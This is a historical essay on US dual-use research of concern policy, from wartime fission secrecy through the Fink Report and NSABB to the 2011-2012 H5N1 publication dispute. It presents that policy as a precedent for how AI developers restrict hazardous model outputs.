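# Dual-use research of concern policy as a precedent for restricting hazardous AI outputs

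## Secrecy in science before 2003, and the ideas this subject needs

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life science research whose results other people could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture, the environment or security. Since 2003 the United States government has tried to decide which of this research scientists should publish, and which they should not do at all. Companies that build large AI models now face similar decisions. They train models not to answer some questions about pathogens, and leave some details out of the safety tests they publish. How far the biological policy can guide them depends on how it worked. That policy grew out of older arrangements in physics and genetics.

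All of these arrangements determine when someone may withhold true and useful information because another person might misuse it. Even when the danger is real, secrecy keeps a result from people who would use it to make a vaccine as well as from people who would use it to do harm. Scientists, journal editors, funding agencies and governments have all decided whether to withhold information at different times, with very different powers.

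### The terms

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. The category is very wide. A better way of growing yeast in steel tanks counts as dual-use because it would interest a brewer, a vaccine maker and conceivably a weapons maker. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers only research whose results could be used to cause harm with little further work, which excludes the yeast method.

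Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The term includes harmless experiments, such as a student putting a jellyfish gene into a harmless laboratory bacterium to make it glow. The policy disputes concern experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In July 2026 the US government defined a category of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it bars from federal funding. Research can count as DURC without changing any organism. For example, a paper that only described an unguarded weakness in a food crop might count.

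Redaction means publishing a work's conclusions while leaving out methods or data. Classification is a legal status that limits information to people who have a security clearance and a need for the information. Verified access means giving restricted information, or restricted abilities of an AI model, only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers worked out the idea in detail only later. An attention hazard is the kind that comes from pointing people towards a danger, even without details. Telling a stranger that the spare key is under the third flowerpot creates an ordinary information hazard. Remarking that people on this street hide keys in their gardens creates an attention hazard, because it may prompt a burglar who had never thought of looking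 to start. Redaction can remove the key's location but doesn't address the risk from the remark, and it can make matters worse if readers notice the gap and conclude that there is something worth finding.

A refusal occurs when an AI model declines to give the substance of what a user asked for, or when a filter blocks the answer. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless or legitimate request, as when a model will not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Many of these tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources alone. Developers describe their tests and safeguards in a model report, often called a system card. Cutting details of a test from the report withholds them from everyone outside the company, whereas a refusal withholds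 an answer from the user who asked. Some of the biology at issue is in silico research, which scientists do entirely by computation.

### Voluntary silence on fission

Physicists faced the question of secrecy first. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more than one new neutron, so the process multiplies. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and at that stage they were right.

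In January 1939, news of uranium fission reached New York. Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), drew on Szilard's recollections to explain the quarrel. Both men wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst would happen and taking precautions.

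By the end of March Szilard and his friends had a workable scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised support, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined, and Fermi reluctantly held back his own paper. The French group under Frédéric Joliot refused. They disliked secrecy in principle, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French group might lose the credit and with it the money for work on nuclear power. An inaccurate American press report had also persuaded them that the important facts were already leaking out. On 22 April 1939 *Nature*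 published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and officially supported research followed in both countries.

A second attempt at secrecy succeeded once Europe was at war. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but gave way when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German physicists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is the best evidence that the secrecy made a difference, though it rests on a guess about what German physicists would have done with the American figure. Weart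 suggested only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

The government took no part. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin did so that June through a committee of the National Research Council. Editors sent him doubtful papers, and he asked a few physicists for their opinions. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect them to be published eventually with the original date. The official history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as "purely voluntary" and very successful. The withheld studies appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024). One revealing paper was published just before the system took effect, because the Berkeley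 scientists who wrote it had not realized that their new element was relevant to fission weapons.

Breit had advantages that few later censors had. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and few laboratories could do the crucial experiments. Even so, outsiders noticed the missing papers. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" during the war and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that fission research was conspicuously absent from foreign journals, and urged him to build a bomb. The censorship kept the measurements from Soviet readers but created an attention hazard, because the missing papers drew notice to the research.

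### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress replaced scientists' voluntary secrecy with a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power. An early draft would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only "related technical information". According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, drafters found it difficult to draw a line between the two, and the final act controlled both.

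Restricted Data is "born classified", which means that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produces it without government money. Other government information becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. The rule worked best on people who were willing to comply. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed. When *The Progressive* resisted in 1979, the government obtained a preliminary injunction against its hydrogen bomb article, then dropped the case after essentially the same information came out elsewhere.

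### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Biologists took a different approach in the 1970s, when they learned to splice together DNA from different species. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University called for a pause in certain experiments, and in 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could continue. Their consensus statement kept a voluntary moratorium on some types of experiment and asked for stricter containment in others. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the statement for the research it sponsored, and later relaxed them several times. According to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink Report, no case of disease from a recombinant microorganism had been reported by the early 2000s.

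Asilomar, the usual example of scientists regulating themselves, showed that they could agree to stop experiments. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the NIH guidelines kept possibly dangerous organisms inside the laboratory but let knowledge circulate freely. Breit's committee had let experiments continue and held back the papers instead. Neither episode offers much guidance on experiments that are safe to perform but whose results are dangerous to know.

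### The 1985 directive

The modern American rule on publication came out of the Cold War. In the early 1980s officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology through American universities. Physics Today reported that the government used export controls and other powers to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies protested. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of technology, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. That December the administration ordered a review, titled *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), meant to produce a policy for "sensitive, but unclassified" science.

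National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* that President Reagan issued in September 1985, has no such middle category. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it defines as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike industrial or proprietary development. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and it must decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Agencies may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified work unless a statute provides for it.

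Academics were mostly relieved, but the directive also tells agencies to review existing grants periodically for possible classification, and both Physics Today and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. The main rule has still lasted. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, and the Defense Department did in 2008 and again in a later memorandum that the First Amendment Coalition described. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) still calls American research open, and focuses its research security measures on foreign interference and on who receives federal money.

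### Unclassified biology and the anthrax letters

A choice between open and classified research made some sense for nuclear physics, because physicists had worked with the security agencies since the 1940s. Most biologists had no such experience, and by the early 2000s few American biologists knew anything about the offensive biological weapons program that the United States gave up in 1969. Some universities refuse classified research. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2006 that an executive order also forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

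Timing was also a difficulty, because an agency that must decide on classification before it awards a grant has to foresee the result, and biological results can be surprising. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice altered the mousepox virus and found, to their surprise, that it killed even vaccinated mice. They consulted colleagues about whether to publish, the journal's reviewers raised no security concern, and the paper appeared in February 2001. No American agency could have classified the work in advance, because it was foreign. If an open NIH grant had produced a similar surprise, the agency could have tried to classify the finding late or let it be published, but it had no general power to require a redacted version.

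Universities also had a reason to refuse informal compromises. Fundamental research is exempt from the arms export rules, but the Congressional Research Service explained that university work stops counting as fundamental if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing it. A laboratory that agreed to withhold part of a result could therefore become subject to export controls.

Few politicians paid attention to any of this until the autumn of 2001. Weeks after the attacks of September 11, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, and five people died. Government officials pointed to a microbiologist based in the United States who had obtained the strain from a culture collection, so the public now had reason to worry about scientists as well as foreign enemies.

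Congress first restricted access to biological materials. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification, and a 2002 law regulated the laboratories that held the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Researchers who wanted to work with these agents had to pass FBI screening, and a few destroyed their cultures rather than submit to it. But NIH's biodefense research budget also rose from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2002, according to Issues in Science and Technology, which meant many more experiments on the organisms people were worried about.

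The letters made it harder to justify controlling knowledge, because the government's account depended on access to a strain. The former weapons programs of Iraq and South Africa provided better evidence, since they had relied heavily on open scientific literature. That November, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan told a newspaper, "Information will kill us in the techno-terrorist age." Some scientists wanted journals to drop the methods sections of papers so that nobody could repeat the experiments. In March 2002 the White House told agencies to check whether they were disclosing information about weapons of mass destruction, and the Defense Department drafted a rule that would have extended controls to basic research. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 then required procedures to protect "sensitive but unclassified" homeland security information, reviving the label that the 1985 directive had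 left out.

Opponents of new controls had a practical argument as well as a principled one. Pathogens other than smallpox occur in nature, the techniques were already in laboratories around the world, and the life sciences had well over 10,000 journals, so no American editor or official could do what Breit had done in 1940. The National Academies assigned the problem to a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its work led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, which gives non-binding advice on dual-use biology.

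## 2003–2007: The Fink Report, the biosecurity board and a definition of dangerous research

According to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for Congress, Fink's committee met between April 2002 and January 2003. Its task was to review the American rules and institutions that oversaw research on pathogens and other potentially dangerous biotechnology, judge whether they could prevent destructive uses of that research, and recommend changes that would still let legitimate work go ahead. The National Academies released the report in late 2003 and published it as a book in 2004. By then scientists and politicians had spent two years arguing about a few published papers.

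### The mousepox and poliovirus papers

Critics of the Australian mousepox paper feared that terrorists would use it as a guide to making a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. Some thought the *Journal of Virology* should have refused it, and others wanted the methods section cut or altered. After the complaints, the journal's editor-in-chief reviewed the decision to publish and concluded that it had been right.

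The National Academies committee agreed, because the researchers had a useful aim, their virus did not endanger people, and the techniques had appeared in many earlier papers. Those papers also gave some reason to expect a more dangerous virus. The effect on vaccinated animals was a surprise, but the committee saw this as a reason to publish, because other scientists could start work on countermeasures. The Australian government reasoned similarly. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, it worried that another group might change a contagious virus in the same way without realizing what this could produce.

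The two halves of the committee's argument are hard to reconcile. If the literature already contained everything important, the paper added little risk, but it also gave defenders little new information. If the result surprised experts, the warning was valuable but also reached potential attackers. In that respect the paper was an attention hazard, and cutting the methods section would have done little to reduce it because specialists already knew the methods.

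The second dispute began in 2002, when *Science* published a paper by Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, who had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. News reports suggested that anyone could now buy the ingredients for any virus. Representative Dave Weldon of Florida introduced a House resolution that criticized the publication, called on editors to show restraint and asked the executive branch to re-examine its policies on classifying and publishing federally funded research. The resolution did not pass.

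Many scientists replied that Wimmer's team had shown nothing new. Virologists had known since 1981 that a DNA copy of the poliovirus genome could produce live virus, and the committee described the new method as laborious and of no technical advantage to a terrorist. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* gives a good reason why the work changed the policy debate anyway: the team had not started with any live virus. Congress had just tightened control over stocks of dangerous pathogens, and such controls matter less if people can make a pathogen without a stock.

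A third disputed paper, also from 2002, compared a smallpox protein with its counterpart in the virus used for vaccination. The journal printed a commentary alongside it that judged the benefits much greater than the risk of misuse. Editors and officials often responded to disputed papers this way in the following years.

### What the committee proposed

The committee found that existing rules protected laboratory workers and the public from accidents but did not deal with deliberate misuse. Nobody had the authority to ask, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. The National Academies committee therefore named seven classes of "experiments of concern", which would:

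1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

People writing rules for AI models reused this list two decades later. The committee wanted informed colleagues to discuss the listed experiments before they began or, if the work was already done, before a journal published it in full detail. It did not propose to ban the experiments. It limited the list to microbes, to avoid improbable scenarios, and expected that others would have to widen it.

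Researchers would first state on an existing form whether their project fell into one of the classes. The form would go to the university's Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), a local panel that already reviewed recombinant DNA work. About 400 IBCs had registered with NIH. An IBC could let the project proceed, reject it if existing guidelines forbade it, or refer it to NIH's national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. That panel could approve the project, suggest a safer design or recommend against it, and the hardest cases might go to the director of NIH.

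The committee wanted this system to cover companies and government laboratories as well as universities, whoever paid for the research. NIH's existing rules bound only institutions that received its funding, though a few others followed them voluntarily.

The committee based all of this on the arrangements that followed Asilomar, which it admired for their flexibility. But local panels that knew how to judge whether a microbe might escape would now also have to judge whether someone might misuse a result. The committee accepted that the panels would need training and, in many cases, new members. Critics doubted that the panels could manage even their existing work. Volunteers usually staffed them, and Shea reported that some critics thought many panels did not oversee research rigorously. There was also a conflict of interest, since a university and its scientists both want their projects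 to succeed.

Reviewing experiments was the second of the committee's seven recommendations. The first was to educate biologists about misuse. The committee said biologists had a moral duty to avoid contributing to biological warfare or terrorism, though it added that nobody could guarantee their knowledge would never help an attacker. The third recommendation left the screening of papers to scientists and journals, and the fourth called for a national advisory board. The committee recommended relying on existing laws to control materials and laboratory staff, with the board reviewing those laws periodically. It also asked the security agencies to build lasting contacts with biologists. Finally, it called for an international forum, because restrictions in the United States alone would slow American research and give little protection.

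### Leaving publication to scientists and journals

The committee firmly opposed government regulation of publishing. Its first reason was that deciding whether to publish a paper takes expert judgment about that paper, and even a good biologist may not see the significance of a result from another field. A regulation would have to describe dangerous results in advance, and any such description would be vague. The committee expected scientists to respond by avoiding biodefense research. It judged this danger "at present significantly greater" than the danger of accidentally publishing something harmful, though it had no figures for either.

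Controls on publication would also often come too late, because by the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues have often heard the results at seminars and meetings. The committee therefore put most of its effort into reviewing experiments at an early stage. It endorsed the 1985 directive and insisted that its own seven classes of experiments should not become a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" science. But it recognized that methods sections, which let other scientists challenge a result, can also help terrorists or foreign weapons programs.

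Journals had already begun to address the security risks of publishing research. In January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on publication and security at the urging of the American Society for Microbiology. The next day a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately, and in February they issued the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The 32 people named on it included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), as well as Fink, Wimmer and an official from the White House science office.

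Nearly all of those present agreed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, although they could not list or define it. If an editor concluded that a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. They also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. These promises conflict in the very cases the statement addressed, and the group left each journal to design its own procedure. Hagmann's *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* reported that some observers saw the statement as a "pre-emptive strike" against heavy-handed government regulation.

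Journals and funders that screened for research of concern found very little. Rappert (2014) collected the figures in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Editors at the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for extra biosecurity review, or about one in 5,300. Editors at the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of the 74,000 biology submissions received between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. By the end of 2006 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, had picked out three grant proposals for security scrutiny and judged that none was a concern on balance.

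The low numbers may mean that dangerous papers were very rare or that reviewers failed to recognize them, and it is impossible to tell which without an independent check of the papers that editors let through. There were reasons to suspect that reviewers missed some. The United States was spending billions of dollars more on biodefense, much of it on work that one would expect to raise concerns, and scientific bodies kept warning that biologists did not recognize how others could misuse their results. The mousepox paper, which became the standard example of worrying research, had passed peer review without anyone raising a security question.

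Most journals were less prepared than these two publishers. David Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, about 12 of those (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and about nine (5.8 percent) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a "dual use" policy meant using two methods of peer review. Most journals still had no written policy when *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* appeared in 2021.

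*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that when editors did find a worrying paper, they usually published it in full, asked the authors to say more about their safety precautions, and often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

### A board that could only advise

The Secretary of Health and Human Services chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004. The Fink committee had proposed a board for "biodefense", and the department changed the word to "biosecurity". The charter gave the board twelve responsibilities, including writing criteria for identifying dual-use research, drafting guidelines for overseeing it, recommending a code of conduct and training for scientists, and advising on national policy for publication. The board could also advise on a particular experiment if it was new or especially complicated.

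The board could have up to 25 voting members, with expertise in biology, law, security and related fields. None could work for the federal government. Interested departments, including Defense, Agriculture and Justice, sent nonvoting representatives. The board took more than a year to start work. *Advisory board tackles life sciences issues* reported that the department announced 24 appointments on June 29, 2005, the day before the first meeting.

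Fink's committee had hesitated over where to put such a board. Scientists were wary of the security agencies and might have trusted an independent board more, but one inside the government would have better access to decision-makers. The committee chose the health department. Regardless of its location, the board had no power to stop an experiment or a paper.

In many cases, the Department of Health and Human Services, which the board advised, had no power to stop publication either. In 2005 it objected to a paper that PNAS was about to publish on what might happen if someone contaminated the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal delayed the paper but then published it. The researchers did not work for the government and had not used its money, so officials could do little more than ask.

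The first manuscript the board advised on concerned the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. In October 2005 *Science* was due to publish a paper by researchers who had reconstructed the virus, and *Nature* was due to publish the last three parts of its genetic sequence. The secretary consulted the board shortly before publication. The board agreed unanimously that the scientific benefits outweighed the risk of misuse, and recommended that an editorial on the biosecurity questions accompany the *Science* paper. *Science* published both in the same issue.

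Some people saw this as a success for the new board, but Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, called it an "11th-hour intervention". The directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had already read the paper and judged that its public health benefits outweighed the risks. Kennedy thought the board should write general principles and leave individual papers alone. He also wrote that he would have published the paper against the board's advice unless the government had classified it.

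This makes the 1918 case weak evidence that the system worked. The board never had to test its influence, because it recommended what the journal already wanted to do. Several authors were federal employees, so the government could have raised the question much earlier. If the board had objected and *Science* had given way, *Nature*, a British journal, might still have printed the sequence. Shea also asked how the board should proceed if its members disagreed, a question that became urgent when they had to vote on the H5N1 influenza papers in 2011 and 2012.

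### The 2007 definition

The board next turned to the general principles that Kennedy had wanted. In July 2006 the NSABB approved draft criteria for identifying dual-use research, along with tools for communicating it and material for codes of conduct. In June 2007 it combined these in its *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*, which introduced and defined the category of DURC.

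The definition begins with the words "based on current understanding". A reviewer should judge research by what people know at the time and not blame a scientist for a result that nobody could have foreseen. The board expected people to reassess research as it developed, since scientists describe their work to others at many points, from the first grant application to the final paper.

The research must also be "reasonably" expected to yield something dangerous. This condition excludes far-fetched scenarios, since almost any result could help an attacker in some imaginable chain of events. But the judgment depends heavily on who makes it. The framework gave the first assessment to each project's lead scientist, at a time when many organizations were saying that scientists knew too little about misuse to make it.

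What the research yields can be "knowledge, products, or technologies", so information alone can qualify.

The definition is narrow mainly because it covers only research that could be "directly misapplied". The board's questions for reviewers help explain that phrase. Reviewers should ask whether a person would have to combine the information with something else to do harm and, if so, whether that other thing is already available. They should also ask how much skill the misuse would take. A discovery that might lead to a weapon after ten more years of research falls outside the category, but it could enter the category if someone else published the missing piece the following year.

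Finally, the misuse must threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies). The definition sets no minimum size for the threat, so reviewers have to judge its size from separate questions about how many people, plants or animals an attack might affect and whether countermeasures exist.

Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall both sat on the board in 2007. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), they wrote that the category of dual use had failed to identify clearly which research might need extra scrutiny.

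### The framework applied to an imaginary paper

For research that met the definition, the board wrote a list of questions that authors, reviewers and universities could use. The list is reprinted in NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. The board wanted restrictions on communication to be "the rare exception rather than the rule", and it offered several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

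An example shows how the questions work. Suppose a mould causes brown spots on the velvet fern, an imaginary houseplant, and garden centers use a quick test to keep infected ferns off their shelves. A team discovers that the test misses one naturally occurring strain. The team's manuscript identifies the strain, explains why the test fails and describes how to fix it.

The paper arguably fits the definition of DURC, even though the worst outcome is that many ferns get spots. The definition includes threats to plants, and anyone who had a fern with the unusual strain could get it through inspection without further research.

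The reviewer first asks what information the paper contains and how new it is, and finds that the gap in the test is new. The reviewer then considers the risks. Someone could exploit the gap immediately and with little skill, but the people harmed would be fern growers and their customers. The board also wanted reviewers to consider public misunderstanding and sensational reporting, so the reviewer must consider a headline about an "undetectable superfungus" and people throwing out healthy plants. If the reviewer had found no risk, the analysis would stop here.

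The reviewer asks similar questions about benefits. Test makers could repair their product within months, growers would lose fewer plants, and other scientists might find the same flaw in other tests. The reviewer then weighs the risks against the benefits, considering how soon each would arrive. In this case the risk comes first, because anyone can exploit the flaw until the new test is ready, but the benefits are larger and last longer.

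The reviewer must then choose what to publish, when, and for whom. The simplest choice is to publish the manuscript as it stands. The authors could also add context by explaining why the finding is useful and stating that the mould does not infect people or food crops and that they considered misuse before publishing. Another option is to delay publication, for which the board required a clearly defined endpoint that everyone had agreed on. "Until the repaired test is on sale" would meet this requirement, but "until it is safe" would be too vague.

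The authors could instead leave out the strain's identity and the reason the test misses it. Other laboratories could not then check the claim, and a rival test maker could not fix its own product. Everyone would still learn that the test had a gap. As a last resort, the authors could send the full paper only to test makers and plant inspectors, or not publish it at all. The NSABB noted that most journals could not seriously consider limiting who read a paper, but thought this option might suit an earlier stage of a project, when health or security officials needed time to prepare countermeasures.

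A sensible reviewer of the fern paper would probably choose a short delay and a paragraph of context. The choice is easy because a repair exists and only a few companies need to make it. If a paper described a dangerous pathogen with no vaccine, a delay might have no natural end, and people in hundreds of laboratories worldwide might have good reason to read the details.

As Rappert pointed out, the framework also set out a process of assessment without specifying how reviewers should estimate or compare future harms and benefits, such as a possible epidemic and a possible vaccine. Some people called for numerical risk models to fill the gap. Within the board, there were hopes for rigorous and neutral calculation, but also an admission that these judgments would always be partly subjective.

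Under the board's framework, if the lead scientist decided that a project was DURC, the university would review it and plan how to reduce the risk. Arms control advocates also objected to the weak enforcement. They argued that institutions had not followed existing guidelines consistently, even when they took federal money, and that a voluntary system without clear penalties would miss cases. The board expected few projects to meet the definition and thought that the first assessment would take scientists little time. Its framework had no force unless the government adopted it, and the board was still waiting for an official response when it received the H5N1 manuscripts in late 2011.

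## 2011–2012: The dispute over publishing the H5N1 transmission studies

The US government funded the research in both H5N1 manuscripts. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each group had altered H5N1, the bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In November 2011 the NSABB advised the journals to leave out the methods and the mutations. Just over four months later it advised them to publish both papers.

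### What the experiments showed

H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a briefing for Congress by Gottron and Shea (2012), reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Nearly all of these people had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily from person to person. CIDRAP News' *US virologists ask NSABB to reconsider H5N1 decision* reported that some virologists thought the true death rate was lower, since nobody knew how many infections had gone uncounted.

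Before the ferret experiments, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals. The answer would help governments decide whether to stockpile vaccine and watch poultry flocks more closely or spend their pandemic money on other threats. An expert panel that NIH convened in 2006 named the question a research priority, and NIH then funded both groups.

Researchers often use ferrets to study influenza because the disease in ferrets resembles human influenza in some respects. The two groups worked independently and used different methods, and both found that relatively few genetic changes let the virus spread through the air between ferrets. The results did not show how likely those changes were in nature, or how either virus would behave in people. Both groups used few animals, and neither had designed its experiments to measure how deadly or contagious its virus was.

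Fouchier described his results in ominous terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and many people mistakenly came to believe that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told senators the following April that they had not (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). Kawaoka's group had worked with a less virulent virus, which did not kill ferrets either. But Thomas Inglesby, director of the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the same hearing that Fouchier's virus did kill ferrets when researchers infected them directly, just as natural H5N1 does. He said he had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people.

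Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, thought someone should have raised the question of misuse much earlier, because the experiments fell into at least two of the Fink committee's seven classes. The NIH panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one of its members, the virologist Robert Webster, recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". The government had not adopted the board's 2007 framework, so nobody was obliged to raise them.

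### The advice to redact

Eight members of the board received the manuscripts by courier from 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them, along with about two dozen nonvoting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a feature Scientific American republished from *Nature*. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but that only approved scientists and health officials receive the methods and data. It had never before recommended restricting a paper.

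Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, told the Senate that the board's members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over whether to recommend redaction instead.

Members explained their reasoning in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude", since a virus that kept its lethality and spread between people could cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. They acknowledged that it was hard to assess who might want to cause such harm and who could. But they thought the world would benefit mainly from learning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, while an attacker would benefit mainly from the details, so publishing the finding without the details seemed the best compromise.

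This compromise left the attention hazard in place, because the redacted papers would still report that H5N1 could be made transmissible between mammals. The board accepted that risk because it wanted to warn governments of the same possibility.

Some board members supported redaction reluctantly. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, thought it a "slippery slope", but the expert analysis persuaded him that others could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the papers back after publication. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also worried that the details would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

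### The journals' condition and the researchers' pause

According to Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011), the board put its request to *Science* orally on 30 November and in writing the next day. The Department of Health and Human Services endorsed the advice, and NIH made it public on 20 December. The announcement also called for more detail on the benefits of the research and the authors' safety measures, and said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

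The department could only ask, as it had in the botulinum case of 2005. *Science* and *Nature* both voluntarily held the papers back, but they would agree to redact them only if there was a system for sharing the missing details with researchers, and none had been built. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted a "written, transparent plan" for giving the information to all responsible scientists who requested it, according to Garrett's *Guest Post*. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editor of *Nature* was also reserving judgment until the government explained how researchers would get the details.

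On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that make highly pathogenic bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on further experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other government agencies said they would observe the pause too.

Board members had compared the moment to Asilomar and discussed a pause in communicating results of this kind. The researchers instead paused the experiments. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* pointed out that their statement did not mention postponing publication. Fauci told the Senate that he had encouraged the scientists to agree to the pause, so it was less spontaneous than the comparison to Asilomar suggests. The pause was planned to last 60 days but was still in force in July 2012.

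### The WHO consultation

The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included scientists who had done the research, people involved in overseeing or publishing it, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both papers under tight security, in full and in redacted form.

The participants concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Nobody had a system for limiting access or could create one quickly enough for the health officials who needed the findings. Someone would have to decide who qualified, send the details securely to laboratories in many countries and make sure the recipients kept them confidential. The participants preferred full publication, but only after a public explanation of the research and a review of the safety questions it raised. Until then, they wanted the pause on experiments to continue.

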